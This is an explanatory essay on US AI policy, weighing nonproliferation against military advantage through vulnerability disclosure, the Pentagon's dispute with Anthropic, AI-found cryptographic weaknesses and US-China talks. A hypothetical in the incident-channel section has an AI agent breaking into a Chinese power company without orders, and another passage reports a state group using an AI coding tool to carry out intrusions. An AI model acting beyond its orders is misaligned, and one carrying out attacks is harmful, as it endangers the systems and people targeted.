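In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks that this process is biased. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically reported more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review, but that figure doesn't show how dangerous the unreported flaws were.

### The stolen tool behind WannaCry

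One of the flaws that the NSA kept was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker run code on another machine without the user clicking anything. The agency reportedly used it for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of a collection of NSA tools and in April 2017 put EternalBlue online for anyone to download.

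On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. If they were right, a weak, hostile state had attacked computers around the world with a weapon that the United States had built and failed to guard.

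Microsoft had published a fix in March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company about the theft. Computers with the fix were safe from the exploit, so slow patching caused much of the damage. But if the NSA had reported the flaw several years earlier, many more people would have installed the fix before anyone could download the tool. The agency's defenders can answer that it gathered valuable intelligence in those years, though outsiders cannot judge how valuable it was.

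Losing an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits would be worse than losing EternalBlue, because whoever had its weights could keep making new tools. People worried about proliferation therefore have a reason to care how securely the armed forces hold AI models, even if they trust the armed forces to use them.

AI may also find more flaws than the process can handle. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the number of flaws AI finds requires the government to change how it decides which to keep for offensive operations. The partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. If the government's own AI found that many in a year, the board would have to decide about 40 cases every working day. It could keep up only by reporting flaws automatically and debating the few that an agency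 badly wanted to keep, or by keeping them automatically, which would be much more dangerous.

The government also runs Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the fixing of flaws that AI finds. Experts who spoke to Eric Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought officials had oversold it, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

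### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the armed forces could use a model they already had. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Pete Hegseth, who had told his department in January to buy AI only on terms allowing any lawful use, rejected the limits.

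In late February 2026 Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. He also threatened to force the company to supply what he wanted under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its model as essential. Hegseth chose the label, which the government had until then reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

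Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures after finding signs that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a version of the label based on a different law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts.

Hegseth had a serious argument that elected leaders and the law are supposed to decide how a democracy fights, and that a commander can't plan around a tool if its maker may object to the mission. Anthropic replied that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government may lawfully buy. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from another supplier, but Hegseth went much further. He gave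 Anthropic a label meant for security threats, which also put pressure on other companies that did business with it.

The ban soon caused problems for the military itself. In mid-July the Air Force ordered many of the country's biggest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them they could ignore the order for now. According to a New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's products, and its senior officials argued that without the company's Mythos model it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also running what current and former officials called critical tests of the model's ability to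 hack into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The former official's phrase comes from arms control, where it means giving up a weapon while the enemy keeps one, and it probably exaggerates what the NSA stood to lose. By Epoch AI's measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about four months behind Mythos Preview in hacking, so the NSA might not have lost much by switching suppliers in the spring. A Pentagon official also told the Times that the department had kept immediate access to the most advanced AI, and had begun using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But four months matter to an agency that is still testing a model on difficult targets, and the NSA's willingness to defend a banned supplier is better evidence of the model's usefulness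 than the former official's wording.

People who want an American lead could therefore defend either side. Hegseth's January memo treats speed as decisive, which is a reason to keep using the best hacking model available. But a force that relies on one company's permission is also vulnerable. The most sensible course for people who want that lead would have been to keep using Claude while paying several competitors to match it. By August, the NSA and the rest of the Pentagon were roughly doing this between them.

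The nonproliferation framing bears less on the original quarrel, because Anthropic's two limits concerned what a legitimate user may do with AI, and the framing is mainly about who can get it. A supporter of the framing could favour the NSA's access and still be appalled by mass surveillance, or the reverse. The supporter would want to know how the agency guards its access, how many people and contractors share it, and what happens to the flaws that the model finds. A weakness that Mythos finds in the Pentagon's copy of a commercial program is usually in everyone else's copy too. The NSA can then protect the Pentagon by getting the program fixed, or save the flaw to use against a foreign network that runs the program.

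Officials seem to see nothing odd in seeking capabilities that they want to deny others. In August the administration told AI companies that it would review new models to make sure they could not break into classified American systems, while the NSA tested Mythos against other countries' secret systems. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". That belief gives officials a good reason to keep such capabilities from others, and military planners an equally good reason to want them. Foreign governments may see another club of "haves", like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the United States keeps what it tells others to do without.

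### A weakness in the mathematics

The NSA had a harder choice to make in the autumn, when AI companies began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Websites commonly use public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even while someone is listening. Its security depends on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a common system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given, much larger number. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem.

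A shortcut for solving one of these problems would be more serious than an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft can fix a mistake in Windows with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and replacing the method everywhere takes years. The replacement also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. The NSA's advisory of 2 December, quoted by the software developer Michael Tsai in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. American spies have the same opportunity, so a secret shortcut could be very valuable to the NSA.

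On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum cryptography standards, which rely on different mathematics designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

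Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack that Mythos Preview helped to find on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. It also describes a new way to attack a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Neither finding affected any system in use. Limiting publication to such findings is sensible, because it helps designers without helping criminals break into systems people use.

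By December the public had spent a confusing week guessing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the 2nd the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. The same day the NSA and two other government offices said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed that there was a new discovery. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken" in the cryptographer's sense, which may mean no more than that an attack is easier than it should be. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, the version that protects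 much online banking, was not compromised. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained".

Some of the confusion came from withholding information from attackers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Soghoian worries about everyone who has to replace their systems, because people who don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell what to replace first, and a rushed change can knock out important services. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, partly because documents leaked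 in 2013 convinced them that it had planted a back door in a NIST standard for generating random numbers.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in mid-November not to use its AI on mathematics that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA itself had spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards, and was guarding the results closely.

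Three days later Reuters reported that Google had paused as well, in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the NSA was considering rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial customers can do, and give the agency a "first look" at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Maura Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate if the agency asked for a halt to one narrow kind of research and the companies continued everything else.

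Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) makes the best-known case against a pause. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography. She welcomes close cooperation with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, but she opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but that doesn't affect the merits of her argument.

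The pause looks more reasonable given that somebody would have to keep a new discovery secret for years while the world replaces a cipher. Suppose that if American companies stop looking, there is a 30 percent chance that a hostile government will find a serious weakness before the replacement is finished. Suppose also that finding it first and warning people speeds up the work enough to cut this to 15 percent, but adds a separate 5 percent chance that the secret leaks. The total risk is then about 19 percent, and the companies should keep looking. If the chance of a leak is 20 percent instead, the total is 32 percent and a pause is slightly safer. Goldwasser's case therefore depends on rivals being likely to find the weaknesses anyway and on American companies being able to keep a secret.

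The evidence on rivals supports her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although it is unclear from their statement whether the weaknesses were the same. One person who spoke to Reuters said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Those estimates leave out unreleased models like the ones that made these discoveries, so the real gap may be wider. Some past secrets lasted longer, such as the American finding about graphite during the Second World War, but the Germans would have had to repeat a difficult measurement to discover it. A Chinese laboratory looking for a weakness in RSA needs only mathematicians, computers and a good model.

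It is harder to be confident that American companies can keep a secret. Clearances are one way to improve this, but they would also sort people by nationality, which was the trouble with Lutnick's June letter. AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world, and one source told Reuters that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Soghoian thinks the plan will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Reuters compares the proposals to the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the export of strong encryption. The current proposals are easier to defend, though, because they would restrict methods of attack, whereas the earlier controls kept a means of protection from the public.

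OpenAI took both positions in one weekend. On Saturday it signed the joint statement, which cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. In a podcast interview released on Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

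Someone trying to limit dangerous capabilities would support much of what the NSA and the companies have done. The companies are adding safeguards to stop customers from using their models to attack common ciphers, and they have limited access to the findings. This person would also want foreign hospitals and banks, including Chinese ones, to get the warning, and officials to name the weak algorithms as soon as the names no longer helped attackers much. Their support for continuing the research would depend on the chance of a leak.

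The military-supremacy framing supports conflicting policies. A code-breaking agency that learns of a weakness before anyone else can read rivals' messages until they change their ciphers, so it has a reason to keep the discovery secret and share it with few people. But a long pause lets Chinese researchers catch up, and the American armed forces need to know which of their own ciphers are weak. The December joint statement tries to take both sides. It calls American leadership essential to the security of digital infrastructure, but also says that cybercriminals and adversaries will inevitably use these AI capabilities.

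The government has so far given up part of its spying advantage. When the NSA told Americans to replace their ciphers, officials in Beijing and Moscow could read the warning too, and an agency interested only in espionage would have said nothing. But according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic paused its research in October. If it paused because of these findings, the NSA had more than a month to study them before warning the public, though it may have needed that time to check the mathematics and prepare its advice. Soghoian asks whether the NSA's own mathematicians had known about the weaknesses for much longer, and concedes that only people with access to classified information could say.

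A rule giving the NSA a first look at every finding would raise that question repeatedly. The agency has a good defensive reason to want early warning, because it protects classified networks. But it would also be deciding in secret how long everyone else kept using a cipher it knew how to attack. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts best able to judge that decision can currently see the findings only if they promise not to discuss them. Congress could require the NSA to tell NIST and the intelligence committees about each finding by a fixed date, so that someone other than the code-breakers could argue for a warning.

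## Can the United States and China limit the spread while they compete?

The United States can keep a dangerous capability from criminals only until somebody else offers it to them. Suppose an American company builds a model that writes exploits and withholds it for two years, but a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model after five months. Criminals have the capability after five months, and the other nineteen months of American restraint do little for defenders. Defenders have only until the earlier release to prepare, so either country can undo the other's restraint.

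Chinese companies currently publish the strongest downloadable models, so people who want to limit the spread of dangerous AI need help from China, the country that supporters of an American lead are trying to beat. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position during the Cold War, when they signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries while racing to build more of their own.

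### The nuclear bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise never to make or acquire one. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over bombs or help other countries build them. Members without the bomb let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and in return they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

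The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put no limit on the superpowers' own arsenals. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 warheads that year and about 40,000 in 1986. But the United States did have to give up its plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The negotiations made little progress until then.

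President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American promises to defend allies also gave them less reason to build their own weapons. The treaty helped limit the spread even though France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and countries without nuclear weapons still complain that the others have not disarmed.

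Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests the treaty as a model for AI in the think tank's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). Some of the conditions that made the bargain possible also hold for AI. Two rivals are well ahead of everyone else, and a terrorist with a pathogen could kill people in either country. Both governments could promise not to publish the most dangerous models and still build AI for their own forces, just as the treaty left them free to build warheads. They could also offer other countries something valuable in return, such as cheap access to hosted models for hospitals and universities.

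Sharing of this kind has backfired before. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. India's 1974 nuclear explosion fits their argument, but India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada had agreed to supply the reactor that produced the plutonium more than a decade before the treaty existed. Access to AI is also much easier to withdraw than a reactor, because the company providing it can close the account.

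AI lacks other conditions that helped the nuclear treaty work. It is harder to inspect than nuclear material, and its suppliers are private companies, including several in China that publish their models' weights to win customers. The treaty also worked by persuading governments to renounce nuclear weapons. Criminal gangs would not sign an AI agreement, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the suppliers.

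The number of suppliers would also grow, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability. Enriching uranium has become easier since 1968, but much more slowly. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore delay the spread of a capability by months or a few years, until a developer in a third country caught up. Defenders could use that time, but the delay would be a much smaller achievement than limiting the number of nuclear powers to nine for decades.

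Nobody has worked out what disarmament would mean for AI either. Without an equivalent, other governments could revive the old complaint about a club of "haves". That accusation would be particularly awkward for Beijing, which formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026).

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The American side began the year's talks with a nonproliferation aim. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep what Reuters reporter David Lawder called "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. China's official account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was vaguer. A foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on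 AI and that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not mention non-state actors.

Even a dialogue was progress. The Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that officials had not held one on AI since May 2024. By July China was asking for technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026).

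Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for the countries to tell each other about "SI incidents". China's State Council announced both but called them an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. CBS News reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

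In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two presidents were still far apart on international rules.

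Shortly after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). This is one official's account of a conversation. Eight days later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

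| 2026 | What was announced | Who announced it | Would it limit who can get dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, in an interview | Yes, if the governments wrote one |
| May | A dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry | No |
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in writing | No, though a warning could help defenders |
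| November | An exchange of testing methods | Bessent, in a speech | Only indirectly |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | No |

None of this is a nonproliferation agreement. The Shenzhen understanding concerns how the two armed forces use AI they already have, so both countries could honour it in full while their companies published any model they liked. It also limits the armed forces only loosely. "Major" could cover only an invasion, or every missile strike. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target that an AI picks is taking part in the decision, but few people would find that reassuring. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 on a narrower point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is easier to interpret because "nuclear weapon" has a clear meaning.

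The incident channel could do more to limit harm. If a gang stole the weights of an unreleased Chinese model, a prompt warning from Beijing would give American hospitals some time to patch their systems, although Beijing would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. The channel could also prevent a government from mistaking a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, a risk that worries experts at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Beijing would want to hear quickly that nobody in Washington had sent it, and would need some reason to believe the denial.

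EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Past channels have failed during crises. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on an agreement under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. The meetings would help officials get to know each other before a crisis. But China cancelled meetings under the naval agreement in 2022 to protest against an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and an unrelated dispute could halt AI talks in the same way.

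### Does China want limits, or want America to slow down?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, believe that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a pause by everyone else would help it catch up. The second is that it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control as precedents.

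Dodge and Hochberg also cite two events from 2025. In July China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. About four of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise without seeking China's consent. Hochberg has founded several chip companies, and the article recommends promoting the American and allied chip industry.

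Their evidence is strongest against treaties that would limit China's own power. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which doesn't provide for inspections, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. It behaved differently on nuclear proliferation. It helped China's bomb programme in the 1950s, cut off that help in 1959, and a few years later faced a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. After that, it had good reasons of its own to keep the bomb from spreading. So a government may keep a promise not to arm others even if it would cheat on limits to its own weapons.

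China's record on this is mixed. American officials concluded that it gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, before it joined the treaty. It presumably saw a nuclear-armed Pakistan as a useful counterweight to India. But China has no similar reason to want terrorists to have a pathogen, and the Tsinghua centre argues that neither country gains if small groups acquire biological capabilities. Xiao's university colleagues and other Chinese experts make similar points about hacking in a collection by the newsletter aisafetychina. One expert calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share.

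Academics do not decide Chinese policy, though, and they have reasons to tell foreigners what sounds cooperative. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that in the earlier talks, China seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which the two countries could be seen to cooperate while they argued about other issues. If so, Beijing may be content with meetings that produce very little.

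Each side attributes the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said in September that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. These explanations appeal to domestic audiences but are weak evidence of what the other side wants.

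Still, Bessent's claim could be partly right. American companies block customers in China, so a Chinese bank cannot openly use the best American model to find flaws in its own systems, while a criminal with a stolen account can use it to attack the bank. The further ahead American models are, the more Beijing should want American companies to guard them carefully. But this gives Beijing no particular reason to restrain Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Beijing should want to restrict them more as their models become dangerous enough to threaten China, which would happen sooner if the American lead were small.

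### Do talks go better from a large lead?

In the paper described earlier, Anthropic expects a wide American lead to give Washington more influence in safety talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, objects that Anthropic has not explained how cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

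Triolo's objection is more serious if the lead looks permanent. A government that expects to stay a year behind can accept an agreement that keeps it there. But if it expects to become helpless, it will want to use every spare chip to catch up, and a limit that it might have accepted as an equal will start to look like surrender. Washington would also be asking Chinese companies to stop publishing weights just as its export controls gave them more reason to publish.

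A large lead can also discourage the leading country from making an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay about verification, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which each country warns the other about its biggest AI projects. Daley reasons that such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. If each government values avoiding a nasty surprise at 10 points and loses 4 by being watched, both gain 6 and sign. But suppose one of them expects its lead to turn into lasting dominance, which it values at 100 points, and the warning gives its rival a one-in-ten chance of preventing this. The leader then loses another 10 points on average, which leaves it 4 points worse off, so it refuses.

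The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for Triolo's view. American security agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation in early September, and Xi still came to Washington later that month. The new rule on remote access to chips took effect on the last day of the summit in Shenzhen. Denial evidently did not stop the two governments from talking. But the talks produced only a channel without published procedures and an understanding without a published explanation, roughly as Triolo would have predicted.

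Mallaby would consider relaxing chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. The offer might win less than he hopes, since Beijing held up most imports of the H200 even though Washington had asked for no safety commitments. Chinese leaders might concede more for Blackwell chips or for the machines to make their own advanced chips, but those are the products that supporters of an American lead least want to sell. Washington made a similar trade in the 1960s when it gave up the NATO fleet, but this time it would be giving up something far more central to the competition.

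Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping such trades out of the dialogue. Technical experts would share research on testing and reducing risks, and restrictions on releasing models would come after the countries had built some trust. This is more realistic than a grand bargain, and it would leave each side less exposed if the other cheated. But it is slow. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so several dangerous capabilities could reach the public during a few years of trust-building.

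### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a scientist. The Soviets also feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the only kind for which a ban required on-site inspections.

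An AI agreement would face the same trade-off. Daley asks what it would take to enforce a rule requiring each country to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so they are fairly easy to find. Their operators could keep records that are hard to falsify, and special chips could prove how they were used without revealing the details of the training. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for a visit when something looked wrong.

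Suppose the two countries run 500 permitted large computing jobs a year between them, and the monitoring wrongly flags 2 percent, or 10 jobs. If one country also hides a forbidden run and the system flags that too, there are 11 suspicious cases. Inspectors who can visit three at random have a 27 percent chance of finding the forbidden run, or 64 percent if they can visit seven. But each visit to a data centre flagged by mistake lets a rival learn about the company's chips, methods and security.

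Daley's main point is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI analysis would help inspectors spot a hidden run, but also help them work out trade secrets from the same records. If the countries then shared less data, more doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more intrusive checks. He adds that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

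Dodge and Hochberg go further and call verification almost impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, and they edited it.) They are right about a model's uses, but their case is weaker for chips. They want the United States to keep chips out of China by tracking hardware and cloud customers around the world. If officials can track chips despite smugglers' efforts, they could also count chips in declared data centres. Proving how someone has used the chips would be much harder.

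Even perfect monitoring of training runs would do little for nonproliferation, because a declared and fully inspected model is just as dangerous once someone publishes it. A limit based on computing power also misses more models over time. A threshold of 10 trillion trillion operations in 2025 would have caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February but missed GLM-4.7, a slightly better model, in December.

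A promise not to publish dangerous weights would be far easier to check than a promise to protect them from thieves, because anyone can see what has been published. American officials already download Chinese models and test them without asking permission. A government could still secretly pass weights to a militia it supported, but it could not make them available to every criminal without being noticed. Security is harder to check because an American inspector who learned how Alibaba guards its models would also learn how to steal them.

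Deciding which models to cover would be the harder part of a ban on publication. The two governments would need common tests for hacking and biological skills, and would have to run them before release, when only the developer has the model. Each could test its own companies' models by an agreed method, and the other could repeat the tests on whatever was published. The repeated tests would expose a Chinese company that cheated, too late to recall that model but early enough for Washington to stop keeping its side of the deal. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a sensible first step.

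The United States would have to accept the same rule, but the Trump administration wants the country to have leading open models and reportedly exempts open-weight models from its own reviews. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why Moonshot should submit to a check that Amazon does not face.

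## Can both aims be joined in one policy, and where does it break?

During the Cold War the United States tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while building tens of thousands of its own. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that the two efforts belonged together. He uses "inhibition" for everything Washington did to slow, halt or reverse the spread of the bomb, and to limit the damage where that failed. Washington signed treaties, defended allies, imposed sanctions, considered preventive attacks, and pressured friends as well as enemies. It wanted both to protect Americans from nuclear attack and to "maintain freedom of action". A small country with a few bombs can deter even a superpower, so each new nuclear state would have been another place where Washington could not safely use force.

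American strength also helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany could more easily do without a bomb if it believed the United States would risk nuclear war to defend it, and that promise was easier to believe when the United States was the stronger side. This helps explain why American governments kept seeking a nuclear advantage long after both superpowers could destroy each other. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the leading theory of nuclear politics explains neither American nuclear strategy nor American nonproliferation policy. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk*, Kennedy was the last president to succeed at nuclear arms control while embracing American primacy. Later presidents accepted rough equality in numbers, but both sides kept seeking an advantage through better missiles.

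In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), scholars discussing Gavin's work mostly accept that nonproliferation was central to American strategy, but some think he makes it look too consistent. When the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Leopoldo Nuti concludes that when the two aims conflicted, the United States put the contest with the Soviet Union first.

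A similar bargain is possible with AI. A friendly government that can rely on cheap American models has less reason to build its own or download a Chinese one, much as West Germany had less reason to build a bomb. But the government would have to trust that the supply will last, and Washington made that harder in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models overnight. An alliance also gives a criminal gang no reason to renounce anything. Gavin's argument is about states, so it supports a joint policy towards allies and weak governments much better than one that also has to deal with terrorists.

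### A different tool for each adversary

The best-known attempt to combine the two aims in AI policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang, then head of Scale AI, had run the newspaper advertisement about an "AI War" two months earlier. Like Wang, Schmidt had money at stake. He founded a company that makes military drones, and the paper recommends that the United States produce them at home.

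One proposal combines the two aims by matching the tool to the adversary. Other states can deter a peer rival such as China because it has a government and data centres to lose. A terrorist may have nothing to lose, so governments have to keep dangerous AI out of reach. The proposal also calls for the United States to compete for ordinary economic and military strength by making its own chips, attracting foreign scientists and using AI in command systems and cyberattacks.

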